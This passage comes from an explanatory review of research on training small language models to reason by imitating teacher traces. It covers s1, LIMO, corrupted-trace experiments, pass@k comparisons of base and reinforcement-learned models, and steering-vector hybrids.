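| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1 | R1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 |
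| LIMO | Several, including R1 | 817 | 57.1 | 44.6 |

DeepSeek's student leads clearly on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, and even the 2024 lead is uncertain because the *s1* appendix lists that student at 58.3%. These results provide little evidence that hundreds of thousands of extra traces help with contest mathematics. Switching the teacher from Gemini to R1 while keeping the same questions changed the AIME 2025 score by 23 points. However, DeepSeek's set covers a much wider range of tasks, including over 200,000 programming samples, while LIMO and the old AIME problems are purely mathematical.

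### Ten examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, cut the training set to ten worked solutions. Their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, and the teacher was Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training raised the student's score from 54.2% to 81.2%, close to the teacher's 83.2%. Five other random sets of ten gave almost the same result.

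The team then damaged the examples in various ways:

| The ten training examples | MATH500 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 81.2 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2 |
| Solutions with the steps out of order | 69.8 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 64.4 |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 |
| Final answers only | 16.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from format, with the student learning to lay out a solution in steps but not to reason better. Thousands of further examples brought no consistent gain, which supports their conclusion. They are surely right that ten solutions, some with wrong answers, didn't teach the student much mathematics.

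The gain can still be real. A layout can't produce a right answer by itself, so the pretrained model must already have been able to do the mathematics on many problems where it scored nothing. It may have skipped steps or failed to end with an answer the grader could read. The content of the examples also had some effect, since mismatched solutions left the student below its starting score.

These were ordinary step-by-step solutions, and Yang and colleagues note that they didn't test formats with self-correction. When they used R1 as the teacher, its long traces worked less well than the short solutions. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether ten examples can teach a model to doubt and backtrack.

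Format is also a poor explanation for the results of s1 and LIMO. Both started from an instruction-tuned model that already wrote orderly solutions and scored about 80% or more on MATH500. Hu and colleagues started from a purely pretrained model, but their student gained 44 points on AIME 2024, while the instruction-tuned version of that model scores at most about ten points higher than the pretrained one.

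### Was the ability already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model can already reason after pretraining and that their 1,000 traces merely activate this ability. Ye and colleagues propose much the same, provided that the model has enough knowledge from pretraining and enough room to write out its reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) is more definite and treats the s1 result as revealing an ability latent in the pretrained weights.

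The traces can't have added much to the mathematical knowledge a model gained in pretraining, because they contain so little text by comparison. At about 5,000 tokens each, 1,000 traces contain some 5 million tokens. Ye and colleagues put the mathematical reasoning data in Llama 3's pretraining at 3.7 trillion tokens, and they describe Qwen2.5's pretraining data as much richer in mathematics and code than its predecessor's.

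The example traces could still have taught the model a new way to use knowledge it already had. A few examples are enough to show the habit of trying one approach, testing it and moving to another. A model may know every step of a solution and still never connect them over 14,000 tokens. Repeated sampling is a more direct way to find out whether it ever connects them.

If pretraining supplies the ability, models pretrained on less mathematics should gain less from example traces. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the LIMO traces. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. This fits the prediction, but the two models also received different instruction training after pretraining.

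The ten-example study's results are less consistent. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.4% to 16.4% and Mistral-7B from 3.4% to 3.8%. DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at 12.4%, although it too specialises in mathematics and its instruction-tuned version scores 45.6%. Its scores on four of six benchmarks didn't change, which suggests that the training barely altered what it wrote. Little or no improvement from a few examples is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

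Larger training sets can help such models. Llama-3.1-8B was also the base for the DeepSeek student model that reached 50.4% on AIME 2024. That model was trained on 800,000 samples, which may have given it a new ability or brought out one that ten examples couldn't. Even LIMO's traces slightly harmed small Qwen2.5 models. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on these traces, and average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

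Benchmark contamination could make a handful of examples look more powerful than they are. If a model saw the test problems in pretraining, light training might just help it recall the solutions. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, months after AIME 2024, so it could have seen that exam. Memorised answers can't explain the gains Hu and colleagues' student made on the 2025 contests, which took place after both Qwen2.5 and R1 were released. Its score rose from 8.3% to 50.0% on AIME and from 1.9% to 34.6% on the February round of HMMT, another high-school contest. Contamination is harder to rule out for the ten-example result, because the MATH problems have been public since 2021.

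A base model's training data may also include other models' reasoning traces from the web. DeepSeek controlled for this by using Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. A model can evidently learn to reason better without training on o1-style traces, although this control used reinforcement learning rather than a small set of examples.

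Newer student models make it harder to test how few traces are enough. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), most of the smaller Qwen3 models learned their thinking mode from Alibaba's flagship models. If a few traces improve one of these smaller models, the traces may be reviving what an earlier teacher taught it. The pretrained-only versions avoid that problem, but they start with high scores. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* lists Qwen3-8B-Base at 76.8% on MATH500 before imitation, above the 70.1% that Hu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-32B, which is four times larger.

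Small sets can still work outside mathematics. *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to identify what people are doing at home. Reasoning examples from a single recorded session raised its score from 10.81% to 29.45%. The study suggests that the teacher used only a few reasoning patterns on this task, which a student could learn quickly. The student still scored below its teacher, no matter how many sessions it was trained on.

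The contest scores are now old. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) still includes s1.1 as an example of training on little data, but OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 83.8% on AIME 2024 and 80.9% on AIME 2025 by early 2025. Developers of newer small models also combine imitation with other methods. For *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral trained on traces from many subjects and then used reinforcement learning. Ordinary imitation left its 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, and its answers sometimes never ended. Mistral instead trained that model to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which made it less wordy and made the later reinforcement learning more stable.

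## Which parts of a trace the student learns from

s1 and LIMO made large gains in contest scores from about a thousand traces each, so the student is probably learning something that nearly every trace contains. It could be the marker words, such as "wait" and "alternatively". It could be the order of the steps, including where the trace turns back or checks a result. Or it could be the factual content, meaning the numbers, formulas and final answer. Several groups have damaged one of these parts at a time, trained students on the damaged traces and measured how much performance fell.

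### The Berkeley experiments

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 intact R1 traces in mathematics and programming. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench. Results were similar with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case fewer than 5% of the parameters. Earlier work had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, so Li and colleagues suspected that the student was learning patterns of reasoning rather than new knowledge.

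To find out which patterns the student learns from, the researchers switched to 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They damaged the content by using traces with wrong final answers or by replacing digits at random. They also removed twelve marker phrases from the traces, including "Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Let me verify". To damage the order, they had another model cut each trace into steps wherever it turned back, checked something or changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems' traces. They did not change the tidy solution that follows each trace.

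| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Intact | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All marker words removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 82.0 | 26.7 | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 84.2 | 26.7 | 53.5 |
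| 67% of steps from other problems | 81.8 | 20.0 | 52.0 |

Li and colleagues give the model's starting average as 56.7%, but its four listed scores average 54.2%, a figure they use elsewhere in the paper. Shuffling every step in the traces gave an average of 56.1%, which is a slight drop from the first figure but a slight gain over the second.

The students trained on wrong answers, random digits or no marker words all kept most of the gain, and the small differences between them mean little. The average score was 62.3% with a fifth of the marker words removed, 65.9% with half removed and 63.0% with all removed. Removing more of the words should not raise the score and then lower it, so a difference of three points is probably noise.

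AIME is a weak basis for comparing the two kinds of damage because their effects there differ by only one problem. Shuffling 67% of the steps lowered the student's score by four problems (13.3 points), and wrong final answers lowered it by three. MATH500 is much larger and separates them better. Compared with the student trained on intact traces, the student trained on wrong answers scored 0.6 points lower, and the one trained on shuffled steps scored 7.2 points lower, which put it below the starting model.

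### Why random digits do so little harm

It seems odd that a student can learn from traces with 70% of their digits randomised and then collapse when all of them are. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being swapped for a random one from 0 to 9. The right digit then still appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. If the student can work out the right digit from the context, training still teaches it that this digit is over five times as likely as any other. With every digit randomised, all ten have a probability of 0.1 and the student learns to write numbers at random. The real case is messier, since the earlier digits in the trace are unreliable too.

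The digit test shows that students tolerate random noise, which tends to average out over thousands of traces. It gives little evidence about the effect of consistently false mathematics, which is a different kind of damage.

The published version of the study, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), is more careful than the first version. It drops the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" and calls structure "a key" to learning rather than "the key". It also says that each training run took place only once, and that the conclusions may not apply to imitation on the scale of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples.

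### Marker words without the accuracy

Li and colleagues report that the student trained with 67% of the steps deleted used marker words 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote answers nine times as long. But its average accuracy was 53.5%, no better than before training. This is the most useful result for telling reasoning from its appearance.

This student wrote at length, expressed doubt and announced checks, but its accuracy did not rise, as it should have if the words or the length were enough to produce right answers. A reader who saw only its traces would probably conclude that it had learned to reason. A count of "wait" in a student's output is therefore poor evidence that the student has copied the ability.

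Length still complicates this case. The student's AIME answers averaged about 6,800 tokens, roughly half as many as those of the student trained on intact traces, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of its lower accuracy. The other two kinds of damage to the order largely avoid the problem:

| Training traces | Tokens per AIME answer | Marker words per AIME answer | AIME 2024 |
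|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13,088 | 143 | 40.0 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 6,798 | 90 | 26.7 |
| 67% of steps from other problems | 12,864 | 165 | 20.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 18,054 | 210 | 23.3 |

The student trained on steps from other problems wrote about as much as the one trained on intact traces and got half as many problems right. The student trained on shuffled steps wrote more and also did worse. (Another table in the paper gives 15,902 tokens for the intact case, which the shuffled student still exceeds.)

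Both students learned to use phrases that signal a change of direction, but not when to use them. More than 92% of the shuffled student's responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on borrowed steps proposed "a different approach" without having tried a first one, and wrote a "Case 2" with no "Case 1".

Removing marker words such as "Wait" made the training data look much less like reasoning, but the student kept most of its gain in accuracy. This makes sense if the useful part is the calculation that follows "Wait", because deleting the word leaves most of that calculation in the trace. It also agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that a student blocked from writing such words still showed many of the same reasoning behaviours.

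### How wrong a wrong trace can be

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* argues more broadly against the importance of factual content. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B attempted each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, producing 22,222 traces that ended in a right answer and 25,778 that ended in a wrong one. Four students trained on one set or the other. On five mathematics benchmarks, training on the traces with wrong answers produced 94.7% of the gain from training on those with right answers.

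The students learned more than the errors they were trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base initially solved about 13% of the training problems. After training only on wrong answers to those problems, it solved 34.6% of them, compared with 36.4% after training on right answers.

Variety in the problems mattered little as well. With the number of attempts fixed at about 64,000, training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked as well as training on 16,000 problems with four each. Two larger students also improved on the benchmarks after training only on problems that they had already solved in at least seven of eight tries, and they did about as well as students trained on 3,000 random problems. Since they could already solve most of their training problems, learning new answers can't explain much of their gain. The paper's "Behavioral Hypothesis" is that imitation mainly teaches a student to organise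 what it already knows into structured reasoning.

The default teacher was a small model from the same family as several of the students, with its thinking mode off. Its traces averaged 1,337 tokens and were closer to ordinary worked solutions than to R1's long, self-doubting traces. The paper includes controls for the choice of teacher and the length of the traces. With Google's Gemma3-12B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on right traces and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. With long traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%, respectively. The result therefore extends to another teacher and to longer traces, but the study did not test a much larger teacher.

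Individual students varied around the 94.7% average. With the standard imitation loss, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11.7 points from right traces and 9.2 from wrong ones, so it kept about 79% of the gain when trained on wrong traces.

A more serious limit is that many of the wrong traces were nearly right. In one example, the problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The trace correctly relies on almost everything cancelling, but it starts the product one term late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student could learn a good method from that trace, but a filter that checks only final answers discards all of its sound steps because of one slip.

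Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested what happens when the errors are worse. They trained Gemma-2-2B on solutions to competition mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on MATH500. Accuracy was 17% after training on human-written solutions, 23% on a larger Gemma model's correct solutions, and 19% on its ordinary wrong ones. They then prompted the larger model to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Training on these alone gave 8%, below the 12% the student scored before any training. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed and the rest were correct, the student scored 18%.

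Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a number puzzle. Three students that started at zero scored 34 to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16 to 21% after training on wrong ones. Students learn less from a solution that is slightly off because a Countdown answer has to hit its target exactly.

A trace can also reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten right and ten wrong solutions from the larger Gemma model. Six of the wrong ones had only minor problems, while four of the right ones were fundamentally flawed. Training sets of right and wrong solutions can therefore contain fairly similar reasoning, which helps explain why students learn similar amounts from them.

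### Traces written to look like R1's

Lippmann and Yang instead tried to reproduce the style of R1's traces. They built two sets of about 18,000 traces, one from R1 and one from GPT-4o with the prompt described earlier. Both sets contained only traces with right answers. For a third set, they had GPT-4o-mini alter the GPT-4o traces so that they led to wrong answers. A fourth set had questions and answers but no traces.

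| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
| R1 traces | 89.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o traces in a similar style | 83.4 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| The same, altered to end wrongly | 80.2 | 26.7 | 51.3 |
| Questions and answers only | 78.8 | 20.0 | 49.8 |

The imitation traces worked nearly as well as the real ones on AIME, and about half as well on the other two tests. Yet GPT-4o, the teacher, scored only 16.7% on AIME even with the same prompt. The student outscored it by 30 points, so the student can't simply have learned its skill at contest problems from GPT-4o. Something in the way the traces were written helped the student use mathematics that GPT-4o hadn't taught it.

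But the title, *Style over Substance*, overstates the experiment's result. The GPT-4o traces contained real reasoning that reached right answers, and Lippmann and Yang say they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. To measure the effect of style, they would have needed to compare the traces with GPT-4o's plain solutions to the same problems. The set without traces can't serve as that comparison because it lacks the reasoning as well as the style. The closest substitute is in the Berkeley study, where training on 4,600 short solutions from a public dataset lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score. But those solutions came from a different source, so style wasn't the only difference.

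Wrong answers also did much more damage here than in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. Training on the altered traces kept only a third of the gain on AIME and about half on MATH500. The difference may come from how the errors arose. In a naturally wrong trace, the answer follows from the steps, including the faulty one. In the altered traces, according to Lippmann and Yang, the reasoning is correct up to the answer, which contradicts it. A student trained on these traces learns that its conclusion needn't follow from its reasoning.

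### Traces for the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had never seen ordinary text, so they had no earlier reasoning habits that this training could bring out.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n, it computes

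f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly expands the open cell with the lowest f until it reaches the goal. The trace lists every cell that the algorithm opens or closes, with its two numbers. Because the rules are exact, a program can check every line of a model's trace, which nobody can do for R1's pages of English.

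Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. For a second, they swapped the traces between problems, so that each maze came with a search through a different maze, followed by the right path for the original one. They trained a third on paths without traces. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained without traces solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct traces 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped traces 83.3%. None of the traces that the swapped-trace model produced was a valid search of the maze it was given.

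With a different type of maze, swapped traces gave 89.1%, against 56.2% for correct ones. Repeating the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, gave largely consistent results.

This shows that a trace can help a model without describing how to solve the problem, but not that any text would help. The swapped traces still had the form of a search and contained general information about grids, such as which cells are next to each other. Every training example also still ended with the correct path.

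The result seems to contradict the Berkeley study, where steps borrowed from other problems did more harm than any other change to the order. In the earlier ten-example study, mismatched solutions also left a student below its starting score. One difference is that the maze model received whole, orderly traces that were always irrelevant, so it could learn to ignore their details when writing the path. In the Berkeley student's traces, only a third of the steps concerned the problem, and nothing marked which ones.

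An experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports this reading. As they swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell, then rose until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. A model does worse with a mix of useful and useless traces than with only one kind.

Even the models trained on correct traces didn't depend on them completely. On mazes that needed searches somewhat longer than any in training, one such model solved 16.2%, and only about half of those solutions followed a valid trace. In the companion paper *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) speculate that the tokens help the model fit itself to the solutions. They object to treating a trace as a readable account of how the model got its answer, but they don't dispute that traces help or that researchers can usefully study why.

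### What "structure" can mean

Li and colleagues use "structure" for the arrangement of reflection, checking and backtracking across a trace. Their experiments suggest a narrower meaning, that each step makes sense given the steps before it. A shuffled trace still contains every check and change of direction, but a step that uses the value of x may come before the step that calculates it. The student then practises asserting things it hasn't worked out. Structure in this sense depends on content, because the content of two steps determines whether one follows from the other. Shuffling breaks many of these links, whereas random digits and small slips weaken them.

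In the maze study, "structure" can only mean a regular form that the model can rely on, because a swapped trace doesn't lead to its answer at all. Language models trained on mathematics may need both a regular form and steps that lead to the answer, but the maze result is a reason not to assume that a trace helps because its steps make sense to a reader.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* offers some independent evidence that changes of direction in a trace matter. It compares the standard loss for each token, −log p, with an alternative, −p. The standard loss has a gradient 1/p times as large, so a token with probability 0.01 gets 100 times the weight it would under the alternative. On short solutions, the alternative did much better for Qwen3-4B-Base, at 37.4% against 22.8%. On long traces full of "wait" and "maybe", the standard loss did better, at 45.6% against 40.5%. The paper's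 explanation is that unexpected tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, whereas many of those in long traces mark a change of direction that the student has to learn.

The simplest other explanation for at least part of the gains is that students write more before answering. The shuffled and borrowed steps show that extra length isn't sufficient. It isn't always necessary either. On MATH, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 36.1% to 76.4% after training on right traces, while its answers shrank from 1,267 tokens to 878. But students of R1 and QwQ write far more than their starting models, as did Lippmann and Yang's students, so longer answers could still account for a good part of those students' gains. Longer answers could also explain the results with swapped mazes, if the model works out the path internally while writing an irrelevant trace.

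Another possible explanation for the jump on MATH is that the model mostly learned to finish its solutions in a form the grader accepts, since it more than doubled its score by writing less. As in the ten-example study, some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning patterns.

Chandra and colleagues favour a third explanation, that students learn best from text close to what they would write themselves. Human solutions had a loss of 0.86 at the start of training, compared with 0.57 for the larger Gemma model's correct solutions. When that model paraphrased the human solutions, Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 30% to 37%. This could explain why students learned more from a related model's wrong traces than from people's correct ones. But the completely flawed solutions were about as close to the student's own writing, with a starting loss of 0.59, and they gave the worst score. Familiar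 wording seems to make a trace easier to learn, even when its reasoning is bad.

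## Whether the ability was already in the student

Suppose a base model appears never to check its arithmetic, but after imitation training it checks often and fixes its mistakes. The base model may already have been checking in a few samples out of hundreds. It may have been able to check but unable to identify when a check was worthwhile. Or it may have gained a new ability from the training traces.

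All three would raise the student's test score, but they predict different results for the base model. If the base model could already solve the problems, it should solve them given enough attempts. If it lacked only a sense of when to use each reasoning behaviour, it should do much better once something else decides when. If it lacked the ability, neither more attempts nor help with timing should make much difference.

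### Hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues gave base models, and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved.

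Longer training widened the gap. These are the results on a test set of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but that the model no longer finds some of the rarer ones. As further evidence, they report that the base model assigns the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers, though they tested this on only two problems.

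*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* offers an explanation for the losses. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal their mean, so the problem has no effect on the update. Easier problems still change the weights, which can make a rare right answer to the hard problem even rarer. In its experiment, the base model solved some problems only one to four times in 256 attempts, and after training, about one in six of these were never solved. That figure proves little, because a problem solved at a rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in the next 256 attempts even if the model hasn't changed.

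### Lucky guesses and overtraining

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models' extra successes were lucky guesses. Besides reading traces by hand, they removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

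*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model called DAPO outperformed its base model at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook DAPO on AIME 2024 when only the answer counted. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the result, though the stricter measure depends on how well a verifier judges long traces.

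Another objection is that an overall score can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed 256 times and retested them throughout training. Some became solvable, but the model also stopped solving more and more of the problems that the base model could solve, which hid the gain. Some of the new solutions may again be due to chance. A second experiment is harder to dismiss, because pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts.

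*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how practising old skills can let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so a model given 256 attempts would fail all of them about 80% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. The model can now solve a problem it had seemed unable to solve, without having learned a new kind of step.

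Which problems a model can solve also depends on the tools it may use. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends the test to models that can call tools. On one class of questions, a base model's pass@64 was 6% without tools and 84% with a single round of tool use. Reinforcement learning expanded what the agents could solve, but only on a small set of problems at the limit of the base model's ability.

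These replies weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. They do less to weaken Yue and colleagues' narrower point that a large rise in pass@1 is mostly a rise in reliability, and that the model can lose some solutions during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three goals separately: preserving rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones.

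### The same test for imitation

Students trained on a teacher's traces did better in this test. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the student that DeepSeek had trained from it on R1's traces, and the student scored clearly higher at every number of attempts. They conclude that a stronger teacher can pass on reasoning patterns that the base model lacks.

However, R1's 800,000 samples could also have taught the student mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* tried to separate better reasoning from new knowledge, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student. The researchers kept only training problems that this model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, then trained it on up to four correct traces per problem from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. These traces were meant to show the student a better way of reasoning without adding knowledge.

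This student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but when both models were given many attempts, the base model caught up and then overtook it. DeepSeek's student of the same size kept its lead. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, a difference of four problems. The base model was still at 56.7% after 512 attempts.

The paper concludes that imitation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. That may be right, but the two students also had different teachers, and DeepSeek's student was trained on far more traces, covering a much wider range of problems. The filter removed the hardest problems along with any new knowledge, and long searches are most useful on hard problems. A better comparison would match the number of traces and the difficulty of their problems.

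Another result from the same paper makes it harder to say that the base model already had everything it needed. Training the base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct answers from its reinforcement-learned version raised it to 74.2%, almost matching that version. Those answers were no longer than the base model's and contained fewer words such as "wait", so the usual markers, length and words of this kind, don't show why they were better to learn from.

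### Steering a model from inside

Repeated sampling shows whether a model can solve a problem, but not which reasoning behaviours it can use. Researchers can study those behaviours by intervening in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in 4,000-dimensional space, and models seem to represent some concepts and behaviours as directions in that space.

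The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations at places where a behaviour occurs and subtract the average over all places. The result is a steering vector v. While the model writes, a program replaces its activation h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. If a vector for backtracking makes the model backtrack more, and random vectors of similar size don't, then the direction plays some part in causing the behaviour. More isn't always better. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), pushing too hard can return the model to its original behaviour.

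### A base model with a guide

The best-known argument that reasoning models mostly learn when to use abilities they already had comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They first derived a list of reasoning behaviours from the models instead of writing one themselves. They collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning models' traces, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained a small network to describe every sentence using at most three features from a short list, which is a form of clustering. Another language model then read example sentences from each cluster and named the cluster's function. Ten to twenty categories were enough to describe a model's traces reasonably well.

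For each category, they searched for a vector that would make the *base* model more likely to write the reasoning model's sentences of that kind. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen traces, to capture whatever the traces had in common. The hybrid then worked like this:

1. The base model writes the answer, one token at a time.
2. The reasoning model reads the text so far, and its activations show which category of step should come next.
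3. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at several strengths.
4. Of the tokens that result, the program keeps the one the reasoning model finds most probable.

The base model's weights never change. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed. These are the results on MATH500:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
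|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3% | 15.8% |

The 91% result that people quote comes from the only reasoning model in the table trained by reinforcement learning. The other four are DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned by imitation. A revised version from 2026 adds more models trained by reinforcement learning. In that version, the hybrids close about 76% of the gap for such models but only 11% for distilled ones. The "when, not how" account therefore has the weakest support for distilled models, the ones most relevant to copying. These models may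 have learned moves that their base models lacked, or their writing may differ too much from the base models' for a few vectors to make up the difference.

Venhoff and colleagues also took the best hybrid apart:

| Version of the hybrid | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 63.4 |
| General vector only | 76.8 |
| General vector, plus random directions | 77.2 |
| General vector, plus the right vectors at random moments | 77.8 |
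| Full hybrid | 84.4 |

They read this as evidence that both the vectors and the timing matter, and the last step's gain of almost seven points is too large to be noise. But the general vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, and it involves no timing. According to their analysis, it mainly makes the explanations more self-contained and more like a teacher's. Much of the gap on this test apparently comes from how the base model sets out its work, as in the study that trained students on ten examples.

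Hidden ability is also fairly easy to find on MATH500. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96.2% of its problems within 256 attempts, so a base model four times larger can probably solve nearly all of them already.

### Who supplies the skill?

In the hybrid, the reasoning model reads every word and chooses what kind of step comes next. Choosing when to check a result can be the hardest part of checking it, because it often requires noticing that something looks wrong. A model that can carry out each kind of step but has to be told when to use it is therefore not yet a good reasoner.

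Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors can't carry enough information to dictate solutions to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors alone, but the reasoning model also chooses which vector to apply at each steered token. In a 1,000-token answer with 12% of the tokens steered, it makes 120 choices. Each choice among 15 options can carry up to 3.9 bits, or about 470 bits in total, whereas a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only about 10 bits to specify. The reasoning model also picks between candidate tokens. The design therefore doesn't rule out the reasoning model leaking answers to the base model, though this doesn't show that it does.

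In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model replaced tokens in a base model's answer wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way worked better than replacing the first 25% or a random 25%. When the base model was Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model was the student DeepSeek trained from it, replacing about 20% closed about 91% of the gap in pass@8. The decisive tokens mostly came early, where the model was choosing an approach.

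The base model can evidently carry out most of a solution once it is on the right path, but in this experiment the stronger model supplied the decisions. A more convincing test would use a guide that can't solve the problems to choose when to intervene. If the base model still improved, the skill would have to come from the base model itself.

### A backtracking signal in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one behaviour, backtracking, in one imitation student, which DeepSeek built on Llama-3.1-8B. They had the student write traces for 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the traces through both the student and its base model and computed a steering vector from each model's activations.

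The best place to take these activations was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

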